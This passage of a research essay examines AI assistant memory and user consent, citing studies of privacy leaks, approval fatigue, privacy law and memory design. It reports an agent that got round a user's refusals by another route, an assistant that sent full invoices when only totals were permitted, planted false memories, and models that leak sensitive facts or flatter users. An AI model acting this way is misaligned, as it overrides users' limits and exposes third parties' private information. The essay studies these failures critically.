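Advertising also works against reminders. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how companies first promised that memory would save users from repeating information, then came to present it as a way of being known. In April 2025, for example, Microsoft's AI chief described Copilot as remembering "who you are" as well as the things you tell it. A user who learned about memory from such announcements would know that it exists, but would also be encouraged to think of it as a relationship.

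Shi and colleagues propose a different reminder, in which the assistant encourages the user to contact other people as well when a conversation becomes emotional. Their results make this more promising than a notice about what the chatbot is, since talking to a human drew many people back towards humans. A friend may be less attentive than a stranger whom researchers have instructed to be supportive, but can also offer more than five minutes of messages.

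### The cost of leaving

Every useful fact an assistant learns about a user makes switching to a new assistant less appealing. This can produce lock-in, in which customers stay with a product they no longer prefer because switching would take too much effort. The woman with the bowel disease would have to explain her diet, symptoms and work history again to a new assistant. She would also lose the many small corrections she had made over the months, most of which she could not list.

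Awareness helps most at the beginning. A user who understands lock-in when she starts can keep her own notes or use two assistants. Once an assistant has built up context about her, understanding lock-in doesn't make it any easier to switch.

Companies that want to attract their rivals' customers have a reason to make switching easier. In March 2026 Google released a tool for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. In the demonstration that Gaertner describes, the user copies a prompt from Google into the old assistant, pastes the reply into Gemini and clicks "Add memory". The reply is ordinary text, so the woman could read it before pasting it and delete the line about her illness. This may be one of the few times she sees much of her record in one place.

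But the reply may be incomplete or wrong. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, a general question revealed less than half of what ChatGPT had kept. Google's prompt may do better, but it still depends on the old assistant to report its own memory. Gaertner objects that such a log contains more of what a system inferred about the user's meaning than of what she said, and any mistakes would be carried over to the new company. The old company would also keep its copy unless she managed to delete it.

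Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop at the university's institute for human-centred AI, proposes taking the memory out of the assistant altogether. The user would control a single store of information, and different assistants would ask it for what they needed. For the woman's shopping list, it might work like this:

1. The shopping assistant asks for information relevant to buying food.
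2. An authorisation service checks whether she has allowed it to see that kind of information.
3. A routing program selects the minimum needed, perhaps a list of foods to avoid without the name of the disease.
4. A log records what the assistant received, so that she can check later.

She could change assistants without starting over, and the store would keep what she had said separate from what a model had inferred. She could also share her dietary needs with one service and hide them from another, which an on/off switch does not allow.

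Stanford HAI warns that switching assistants will become harder if a few AI companies hold people's memories. This prediction is plausible because the companies best placed to build portable memory also gain the most from keeping users' memories in their own systems, but it does not show how many users feel trapped now. European and Californian law already give people rights to move their data, but Stanford HAI says the technology to make those rights useful does not yet exist at scale. Earlier personal data stores struggled because users had to do too much of the work. A single store would also attract thieves, and people might find it hard to refuse access once every service expected it.

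Portable memory does little for someone who would miss a particular assistant, because a different model given the same facts may not sound like the one she knew. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found emotional attachment in about a fifth of the posts it examined by users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Some users described intense grief when a character was deleted or became unavailable. People who post about a chatbot are probably more attached than those who don't, so these posts don't show how common such grief is.

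For these users, deleting an AI's memory can itself be painful. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a questionnaire on attachment to AI, lists strong negative emotions after such a deletion as a sign of emotional dependence. Users are supposed to be able to delete memory so that it stays voluntary, but this may become harder as their attachment grows. A user with two years of saved conversations may find it harder to erase them than a new user would find it to decline memory, even though both have the same settings.

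### Attachments that adults choose knowingly

Defenders of companion chatbots can reply that all relationships are like this. People marry, make friends and adopt dogs before they know what the relationship will be like, and the relationship changes what they want. They also know that losing it may hurt. Nobody thinks this makes their consent worthless. If an adult understands that a chatbot is software, enjoys its company and accepts that the service may close, it would be paternalistic to call her choice invalid just because she has become attached.

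The evidence partly supports this reply. Guingrich and Graziano found that using Replika for three weeks had no overall effect on people's social health compared with playing word games. Kirk and colleagues found neither benefit nor harm to emotional or social health from a month of using a relationship-seeking model.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, also reject the idea that attachment is harmful in itself. They reserve "overreliance" for reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces a person's autonomy. They studied conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, and found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2% of conversations but visible harm in only 10.5%. Harm may be more common than this, because transcripts miss what happens away from the chatbot.

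Akbulut and colleagues suggest that reflective endorsement could guide designers when users' attitudes to sharing change. Roughly, a person reflectively endorses a preference if she still approves of it after considering it and how she came to have it. This is a better test than asking only whether she wants to continue. The woman might look back in June and decide that the evening conversations helped her through a frightening illness. Or she might realise that she had stopped calling her sister because the assistant was easier to talk to, and wish she hadn't. To act on that regret, she would need to be able to find and remove what she had shared.

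The comparison with marriage works less well for people who never set out to find a companion. A third of the British adults whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions, which found that members had mainly formed these relationships unintentionally while using ordinary assistants. Someone who accepts memory to get better help with spreadsheets has not also chosen a confidant, though she may choose one later.

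The reply is weakest for minors. Mill excluded children from his defence of free choice, and a 13-year-old has less experience to help her judge whether a relationship is good for her. The trials by Akbulut, Kirk and Fang and their colleagues all studied adults, so their mild results offer little reassurance about teenagers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, warns that remembered details and shared history can deepen emotional bonds. It recommends clear ways to delete memories, start over and leave without guilt or emotional pressure.

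People in crisis are another exception, whatever their age. Nguyen and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleged that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from other activities before dying by suicide. The allegations do not isolate the role of memory, but they describe a situation in which it would be unreasonable to rely on the user's own judgment of the relationship. The trials cannot show how often such cases occur, because they mostly studied people who were coping reasonably well. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could also stop a conversation and alert the researchers at any time.

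An adult who has been through a crisis before might still make a useful choice in advance. While she is well, she could tell the assistant not to remember what she says at her worst moments, or to remember whom it should suggest she call. That choice would be more informed than one made on her first day with the product.

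## When assistants act on what they remember

In the examples so far, answers shaped by memory went only to the user. The woman with the bowel disease could read the message to her landlord and delete the sentence about her illness. Some assistants can now send email, book appointments and buy things on their own. If she types "ask my landlord to fix the toilet" and the assistant writes and sends the message, the landlord may read about her illness before she knows the message mentions it, and deleting the memory entry afterwards won't undo that.

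She therefore has to be aware of each action the assistant takes using what it remembers, as well as what it has stored. She has to know that it has kept a note of her illness, when it is about to share that fact, and with whom.

*AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the American think tank New America, argues that consent becomes "diffuse" when one prompt sets off actions across many services that the user neither sees nor authorises. In its example, a user asks an assistant for help finding a physical therapist. Later, while she is applying for disability accommodations, the assistant uses that request to recommend insurance cover without any direction from her. The brief also warns about outdated records. An assistant renewing a driving licence might submit an old medical record, and the user could lose a benefit without being told why.

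People give this kind of discretion to other people. An executive's consent is still valid when she doesn't approve every letter her secretary sends, because she can expect a secretary who knows about her illness not to mention it to a landlord. If she could expect the same of an AI assistant, knowing about its memory and asking it to act might be enough permission. Whether it is enough depends heavily on how well models judge what to tell whom.

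### One fact, two recipients

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory of that judgement, contextual integrity, in a 2004 article. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises the theory as defining privacy by whether information flows appropriately given people's roles, purposes and norms, rather than by whether facts are public or private. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission, such as a promise of confidentiality or a legal duty to report.

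| Parameter | Email to the manager | Message to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman, with the assistant's help | The assistant, in her name |
| Recipient | Her manager | Her landlord |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | A bowel disease | A bowel disease |
| Terms of transmission | She chose to disclose it to explain two absences. | She made no choice, and tenants do not normally have to explain their health to get a repair. |

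The subject and the type of information are the same in both columns, so a rule based only on the type, like Claude's sensitive-topics setting, treats both messages the same way.

The message to the landlord could still be appropriate if the tenant chose to disclose her illness. A broken toilet is a more serious problem for someone with a bowel disease, and she might say so to get a plumber sooner. Under the norms of renting, only the tenant may bring up her health. People disagree, however, about whether a job applicant should mention an illness, and there are few customs yet about what software may say in a person's name. Contextual integrity is better at showing where a disclosure went wrong than at deciding cases where the norms are new or contested.

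### What models tell landlords and lenders

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) based a test, *CIMemories*, on the theory. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each. They gave a model all of one person's details as memories, then asked it to write to a particular recipient for a particular purpose. Each person had about 46 such tasks, and a detail that one task required might be inappropriate in another.

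Some of the failures were glaring. A message negotiating a lease with a landlord included the date the nursing board had suspended the tenant's licence. A loan application described the applicant's weight loss, and a note to a company's benefits coordinator included the case number of a divorce.

The main score is the share of details that a model revealed at least once where it should not have. For GPT-5 this was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running each prompt five times raised it to 25.1%. Any single message was unlikely to reveal a particular detail, but the leaks accumulated across tasks. They also varied between runs of an identical prompt, so finding no leak in one message would tell a user little about the next.

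Across the eight models, the five-run score ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o was the most discreet, but it also included the smallest share of the details its messages needed, 44%. Instructing GPT-5 to be more careful produced the same trade-off. Models tended to pick the right general subject but say too much about it, for example by telling a financial aid office about money matters irrelevant to the application.

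GPT-5 also decided which details were appropriate for each task, which may have raised its own score. As a precaution, the researchers had it answer as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy, and they counted only the cases where all three agreed. The violations they counted are therefore fairly clear, but the count leaves out the disputed cases, where a user would most want a say.

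These models date from 2025 or earlier, and training can reduce the weakness. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model to distinguish between recipients and purposes. After 48 tasks, its score on the same benchmark stayed below 5%, compared with about 26% for the untrained version. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model tuned to be more helpful may start volunteering sensitive memories, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Even a user who knows all about her assistant's memory cannot tell whether the latest update reduced the weakness or made it worse.

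### Memories that intrude on unrelated tasks

PersistBench, which found very high rates of flattery, also measured how often models use memories that are irrelevant to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues paired 200 questions on one subject with memories that included other subjects, and counted an answer as a failure if an irrelevant memory had clearly influenced it. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 on 18%, Gemini 3 Pro on 59.5% and one version of Qwen3 on 91%.

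Ordinary rates are probably much lower, since the researchers selected and scored these questions as severely as the ones about flattery. When they randomly shuffled the memories among the questions, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous levels. Memories seem to intrude mainly when something in the task resembles them, as with the woman's bowel disease and the broken toilet.

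Using a second model to choose the relevant memories reduced the average failure rate from 50% to 31%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test assistants that use tools. An irrelevant memory in a conversation may only irritate the user, but an assistant that includes it in an email discloses it to someone else.

### What Gemini sent by email

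In their audit of memory in commercial assistants, Jarin and colleagues also tested whether Gemini could leak remembered facts by email. They gave it email access in accounts where it had learned about people they had invented. They counted a leak only if the fact reached the recipient's inbox and had not come up in the current conversation, so that memory was the only possible source.

The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once. The leaked attributes included a home address, an immigration status, a miscarriage and heavy drinking. Identifiers such as passport and social security numbers were largely protected, but that protection would not have helped the woman with the bowel disease. Software can recognise a passport number by its format far more easily than it can identify health information that should stay out of an email.

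This proof of concept shows that a fact from memory can reach an outsider's inbox, which the tests of written messages could not establish. Because it used prompts meant to provoke leaks, it does not show how often Gemini would reveal something when a person asks it to write to a plumber. It also does not show that Gemini is worse than its rivals. The researchers tested only Gemini because the other assistants did not complete such tasks on their own. Outsiders can also plant false memories, which an assistant may later act on as if they had come from the user.

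### Whether people read approval prompts

The obvious safeguard is to ask the user before each action. In *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?*, the campaign group Privacy International calls on AI companies to explain what prevents an assistant from making a payment without the user's clear approval. Unlike a settings page, a good prompt shows the woman the specific message and its recipient while she can still stop it. If she reads the prompt and agrees, she has given real permission.

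However, people who see many prompts may stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's programming assistant approved 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

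The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, and even people who had seen few prompts mostly missed the danger. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they do exercise judgement when asked to approve a whole task rather than a single command.

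Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports, likewise concludes that frequent and uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence of consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that such a record may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. Refusing does not always stop the agent either. One person interviewed for that study turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

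People might be better at supervising everyday errands than programming commands, which are hard to read. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the task required. Participants who had to approve every action allowed about 40% of those extra actions. Some were arguably welcome, such as a call to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. But 35% let the assistant read private messages, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

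Another group in the study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They let through more of the extra actions, about 60%, mainly because they chose "ask" for most rules and then approved the requests. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomized. People reported feeling highly in control under every arrangement, including the least protective one.

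The content of the prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor. The assistant copies the full invoices into a file and asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt reveals the problem. A prompt reading "Send message to landlord?" would look just as harmless to the woman.

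The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

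The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, but the drop from the first to the last is large. With a comparable prompt, the woman would see that the message mentions her bowel disease and that the information came from an email to her manager, and she would probably catch the problem. But she would also need twice as long for each decision, which is a burden if the assistant sends 30 messages a day. The best prompt also still let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

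Users could save time by deciding in advance how an assistant may reuse a memory, but they can misjudge what their own rule permits. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni, 2026) reports a pilot in which 20 adults chose when an assistant could use its memory of a desk they had bought for a temporary workspace. After seeing one example of what their rule allowed and one of what it blocked, ten mispredicted, or were unsure about, at least one of two further uses, such as recommending a bookcase for a new flat. The participants were the researchers' friends and classmates, and most finished within a minute. Still, two careful people could easily disagree about whether a new flat counts as the same task.

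Approving each action probably works well for someone whose assistant sends two messages a day, because she can read each short draft and notice any mention of her illness. It works worst for people who delegate a lot, who also have the most to gain from an assistant that acts. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace approval of each action by default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. In Anthropic's programming tests, the check caught 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Where such a check works, it protects people even when they aren't paying attention. But those tests do not show whether it would catch a true but unwanted sentence about an illness in a message the user requested.

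### People who never agreed

Privacy International imagines a woman called Layla who asks her assistant to book a restaurant for her book club and tell her if anyone would have to travel for more than an hour. To answer, the assistant needs to know where all the members are coming from. Layla may fully understand what her assistant does and be happy with it, but the other members gave their addresses to a friend, and her permission to share them cannot replace theirs.

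Requiring permission for every mention of another person would be absurd. People have long kept address books and diaries and asked friends for advice about their relatives, and much of what an assistant remembers about others is just as harmless. The situation changes when the assistant acts on what it remembers. Someone who confides in a friend relies on that friend's discretion, but if the friend tells an assistant that sends messages, keeping the secret also depends on what the assistant includes in them.

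Suppose the woman's sister tells her in confidence that she is pregnant. The woman mentions the pregnancy when she asks her assistant what to cook for the sister's visit. A week later, the assistant emails their mother about the visit and explains that there will be no soft cheese because the sister is pregnant. The woman never meant to tell anyone. The sister had no settings to change, no list of entries to check and no prompt to refuse. Even if she had known all about the assistant's memory, she could have protected herself only by not confiding in the woman.

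The email test shows that this kind of disclosure is possible. Gemini sent out facts including relatives' names, a mother's maiden name and an account of a family estrangement, though the families were invented. PersistBench found a different mistake, in which models applied facts about the user to another person in a similar situation. If the woman asked for advice for a colleague with stomach pains, the assistant might write to him as though he had her disease.

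Some people never knowingly deal with the user's assistant. In another of Privacy International's scenes, Layla's assistant overhears her argument with a relative and asks Layla about it the next morning. Layla could at least look for the microphone setting, but her relative was only having a conversation with her.

People who share an account are in a similar position. One member of a household may have turned memory on, or left it on, while the others assume their chats are private. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with several users, treats every fact as exposed to all users when they share one agent. A teenager who asks for dinner ideas could learn about his mother's illness from the reply. If he asks the assistant to email a friend's parents about staying for dinner, the email could reveal it to them too. Deleting a chat may not help, because assistants sometimes still disclose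 deleted facts.

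## Protections that do not rely on the user's awareness

A rule about what companies may do with memories could help people like the sister whose pregnancy ended up in an email. She was never the assistant's user, so no settings page could have helped her. Such a rule could also help users who don't know what their assistant keeps, or who know but have given up correcting it.

### Murky consent

Such rules can coexist with consent. In *Murky Consent*, a 2024 article on American and European privacy law, Solove proposes keeping consent but letting it justify much less. He objects that the law treats consent as all or nothing, so once a person has agreed, the company may use her data in a great many ways. He thinks most permission to use personal data falls somewhere between valid consent and no consent, because people don't read the terms, can't foresee the consequences and often have little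 choice.

Solove prefers Europe's requirement that people consent through a deliberate act to the American practice of treating silence as consent. But he worries that having a record of users' clicks makes a company bolder, whereas a company that relies on silence knows its position is weak. This is partly speculation about how companies think, but a company that could show that every user had pressed "Allow memory" might well feel entitled to use information about the woman's bowel disease in any context.

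He also rejects letting the government decide every use of data. Some people gladly trade their data for a discount, and a state that overrode every flawed decision would leave them with few decisions of their own. Doubtful consent should therefore give a company only a "very restricted and weak license", with four duties attached:

- The company must obtain consent appropriately, without trickery and by a method that matches the risk. A posted notice can be enough when the risk is low. Greater risks call for an opt-in, and high ones for warnings that slow people down.
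- It must not thwart reasonable expectations. If people would not reasonably expect a new use, such as training AI on their data, a new line in the privacy notice does not permit it.
- It must be loyal, which means putting people's interests before its own.
- It must avoid unreasonable risk, both to the person and to society.

The duty about expectations would cover the message to the landlord. "Reasonable" refers to common social norms, so the woman would not have to prove what she had in mind when she wrote to her manager, and the company could not excuse itself by pointing to a help page. The duty about risk allows more than it may seem to. Solove notes that a person can agree to become a firefighter but can't agree to the danger of flammable products, because society accepts a high risk when something worthwhile comes with it. By that test, remembering the disease is easy to defend when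 it helps with the shopping list, but not when it serves no particular purpose.

Solove leaves the boundaries vague on purpose. He wants companies to feel uneasy whenever they rely on murky consent, and regulators to judge disputed uses case by case. But this vagueness may also hurt users. A cautious company might refuse to remember anything about health, and a woman who is tired of explaining her diet would lose a feature she wants.

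Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, points out that Solove's rules for obtaining consent depend on the level of risk, but he does not say what separates high risk from low. She thinks any consent a company relies on should be meaningful, whatever the risk, and she takes her standard from American cases about online contracts. Courts ask whether the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice and whether the customer unambiguously agreed. One court refused to presume that a person who clicks a box has notice of text she can find only by scrolling or following a link.

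If companies applied Elvy's standard to every memory entry, the careful requests would tire users as cookie banners do. In the study by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT users with saved memories had about 32 entries each. Elvy's standard suits the single decision about whether to have memory at all, and Solove's duties can then govern what the company does.

Solove's proposal also changes what justifies the practice. He asks what people would agree to if they could decide well, and wants the law to hold companies to that. But on Faden and Beauchamp's account, a user can authorise something only by an act of her own, and hypothetical agreement is not an act. If she never decided but the company treats her well, its conduct may be acceptable because it is good for her, and her supposed consent adds little. Solove more or less grants this by calling such consent fictional. His theory gives little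 support to companies that defend memory by pointing to what users know, because under it they must answer for how they behave.

### Whether a company can be loyal to its users

Loyalty is the most disputed of these duties. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors and lawyers do. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) fear that the proposal would encourage complacency about the power of online platforms. Their *Symposium*, which introduces a debate on that essay, lists several problems with the idea, using Facebook as the example.

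Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, especially while only advertisers pay. Doctors need sensitive information to treat a patient, whereas Facebook doesn't need it to connect people but demands it in exchange for the service. Clients of doctors and other professionals normally understand and approve the main terms of the relationship, but surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that it collects data to classify their interests and traits.

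Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that a duty of loyalty to users would not conflict with directors' duties to shareholders, because the company would owe the new duty and its directors would keep their existing ones. Delaware corporate law, the law at issue, requires directors to keep the company within the law even when they think breaking it would make more money. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock owe fiduciary duties to investors when they act as investment advisers, and courts see no contradiction in that. Tuch adds that a strong temptation to exploit people is often the reason for imposing a duty of loyalty.

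Tuch seems right about the law, but the worry about incentives remains. A duty that cuts into revenue needs a court or regulator that can detect breaches. An investment adviser's trades leave records, but even an expert would struggle to find a slight bias in an assistant's comparison of two jobs. Specific prohibitions, such as a ban on using health entries in memory to choose which products to recommend, would be easier to enforce than a general duty to put users first.

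Assistants also fit the fiduciary model better than Facebook did. They give individual advice and need some personal information to do it well, and many users pay for them directly. A company funded by subscriptions has less reason to betray its users than one funded by advertising, though it still gains if they find it hard to leave. A duty of loyalty would also address the problem in Cain's experiments, where advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest exaggerated more. The duty requires advisers to keep the conflict from shaping their advice, whether or not the client knows about it.

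### What the law requires in late 2026

European law already contains versions of several of Solove's duties. The GDPR text that Elvy quotes defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The regulation also requires a statement or a clear affirmative action, and knowing about a default and leaving it alone is neither. A person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

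Consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data. A company may instead argue that it needs the data to provide a service the user requested, or that it has a legitimate interest that the user's interests do not outweigh. Awareness helps the company more with the second argument, because people's reasonable expectations count when those interests are weighed. A note that a user likes short emails might well pass this test. Health data is in a special category, and a general-purpose assistant will usually need the user's explicit consent to save it, not just the user's awareness that it might be saved.

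The GDPR also requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. This is close to the rule needed for the message to the landlord. A company could try to get around this requirement by naming a purpose as broad as personalisation, but Europe's data protection authorities warned in 2013 that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague.

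A user's awareness of how memory works excuses almost no failure to erase her data. If she withdraws her consent, she can have the data erased unless the company has another legal ground for keeping it. There are exceptions, including one for legal claims, and OpenAI kept deleted ChatGPT logs for this kind of reason during the New York Times case. A company would have a much weaker excuse if its assistant kept repeating a deleted diagnosis because a summary still contained it, however well the user understood the system.

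These rules may change. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), EU governments agreed on 21 October on a position for simplifying data protection and privacy law. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, says that the governments passed a change with "massive loopholes for AI", but the change is not yet law. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing GDPR applies until they agree.

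Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and does comparable harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company can't defend itself just by showing that the user knew about the memory, though that knowledge could be evidence that the technique did not impair the user's decision. The requirement of significant harm leaves much petty manipulation outside the ban, and according to the Act's preamble, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative.

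California regulates companion chatbots, a category that can include general assistants if they meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The state's first law on them took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that operators may not let such a chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and that this protocol includes referring people in danger to crisis services. The law relies partly on awareness, since operators must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

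A second law, signed on 10 September 2026, relies much less on awareness. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that it limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and exposes companies to liability if they fail to act. A 15-year-old who knows she is talking to software gets the same protection as one who does not. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. Checking ages could mean collecting more information about adults, even though the law also restricts targeted advertising.

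Neither California law does much to protect an adult's memory entries. Elsewhere in American law, the user's awareness may excuse more of what a company does. Solove describes how the Federal Trade Commission has pursued companies that broke the promises in their privacy notices. A company that describes its memory feature accurately and does what it describes has a fairly good answer to such a complaint, but a company whose delete button leaves the fact stored does not.

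### Protections in the design of memory

Companies could build many of these duties into the software, so that users would not have to invoke the law.

| Measure | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off until the user chooses it | The system stores nothing about a person who has never heard of memory. | Misuse of whatever she later allows |
| Exclusion of sensitive topics | Her disease stays out of memory unless she opts in. | Harmless facts that reveal the disease in combination, and recall from saved chats |
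| Expiry dates | Old moods and finished job searches stop shaping answers. | Lasting facts, and summaries that drew on an entry before it expired |
| Separate stores | The software that writes to a landlord can't reach health entries. | Misuse within one store, and tasks that need facts from two |
| Outside audits | Someone other than the company checks that the other measures work. | Harms that the auditor does not test for |

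If memory is off by default, some people who would enjoy it will never find the setting unless the assistant asks them. A standing rule that the user can adjust is the best way to exclude sensitive topics, as in Xu and colleagues' FENCE system.

Expiry dates would address a recurring complaint in *Before Bringing It Up*. One user's companion was still treating her as ill weeks after a cold. Another user, who would have preferred the system not to keep a passing mood at all, said that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough". A week would be too short for a chronic illness, so the dates have to depend on the kind of fact. The woman's disease might stay until she removes it, while her fear of dismissal might lapse after a month unless she brings it up again. For whole conversations, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an "ephemeral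 mode" for companion chatbots, in which the operator has 48 hours to permanently delete the history and anything personal the user entered. Such a deadline is easy to test, unlike a promise to keep data no longer than necessary.

Separate stores differ from telling the model to be discreet. *Before Bringing It Up* tests a set of written instructions and acknowledges that the model still has access to all the history, even when told to ignore an item. A real barrier would remove the forbidden material before the model started writing. If the woman's health entries were in a store that the email tool could not open, the model could not send them from that store to her landlord, even if its judgement lapsed. The shopping list would still need something from the health store.

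Auditors could open accounts for invented people, as Jarin and colleagues did, and inspect the company's servers, which no outside researcher can. California has moved in this direction. According to Legiplex, a version of the bill that became Adam's Law would have independent auditors report their findings to the state's Attorney General. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that by mid-September the governor had signed bills on independent audits as well as chatbots. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a conflict of interest too, so it matters who picks the auditor and who sees the results.

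### When an assistant should mention what it remembers

Even good storage rules don't determine how the model uses the memories it receives. *Before Bringing It Up* draws on interviews with eight people about moments when an AI companion had remembered, forgotten or raised something about them. They liked being remembered when it continued something they shared with the companion. One praised a companion for asking whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried. Another liked that a role-play character repeated a gesture from an earlier scene, putting her hand in his pocket, without announcing that he remembered it.

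Even an accurate, relevant memory may be unwelcome and the wrong thing to use. An AI companion asked a user whether she was all right while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days before. One user asked for an iced drink and got a reminder that she avoided cold things. "He does not respect my current choice," she said. Others disliked being given a label such as "introverted" on the basis of a few remarks. These accounts come from eight interviews, which can't show how common such reactions are.

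The researchers turned the interviews into a procedure called Reconsider. For each memory, the model checks whether it is still true and about the right person, whether the user permits this use, whether it would improve the answer, whether this is the right moment, and whether it supports the conclusion the model wants to draw from it. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first.

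The assistant should ignore the disease for the message about the toilet, but it could use that information for the shopping list without mentioning it. The comparison of jobs is harder, because working from home may matter a great deal to her or she may want to leave her illness out of it. The assistant could ask whether she wants it to take her personal circumstances into account. Under the procedure, the question should not name the sensitive fact, since someone else may be looking at the screen.

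In the interviews, people often preferred the assistant to use its memory without mentioning it, but they are least likely to notice this kind of use. This hardly matters for a shopping list, but when a memory could sway a choice of job or doctor, the assistant should say that it is using that memory, even if the answer reads less smoothly.

The evidence that Reconsider helps is modest. Five models answered 80 invented scenarios with and without it, and two other models judged the 400 pairs of replies. GPT-6 Pro preferred the replies written with the procedure in 36.5% of pairs and the ordinary replies in 21.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 preferred the replies written with the procedure in 50.8% and the ordinary replies in 28.0%. The rest were ties. The judges often disagreed, and no human users rated the replies. In a smaller test on two models, both versions contained the same general conversational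 advice, and adding the instructions about memory raised the net preference by only about six to eight points. The procedure can also make a model too cautious. When a user said that "that thing" was keeping her awake, the model refused to guess, although it had information about two likely worries and could have asked which she meant.

### Measuring over-personalization

Using memories where they don't belong is common enough to have its own benchmark. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote 1,700 test questions about 20 people with long conversation histories. The questions look for three kinds of over-personalization:

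- Irrelevance: a user who often talks about cooking asks how two internet protocols differ, and the answer brings in cooking.
- Sycophancy: the model accepts a false claim, confirms a memory that does not exist or takes the user's side in a moral dispute.
- Repetition: the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers, so a higher score means more variety.

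The researchers tested models with no memory, with a simple search of past conversations, and with three more elaborate memory systems. A score of 100 would mean no over-personalization.

| Model | No memory | Simple search | Mem0 | MemOS | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
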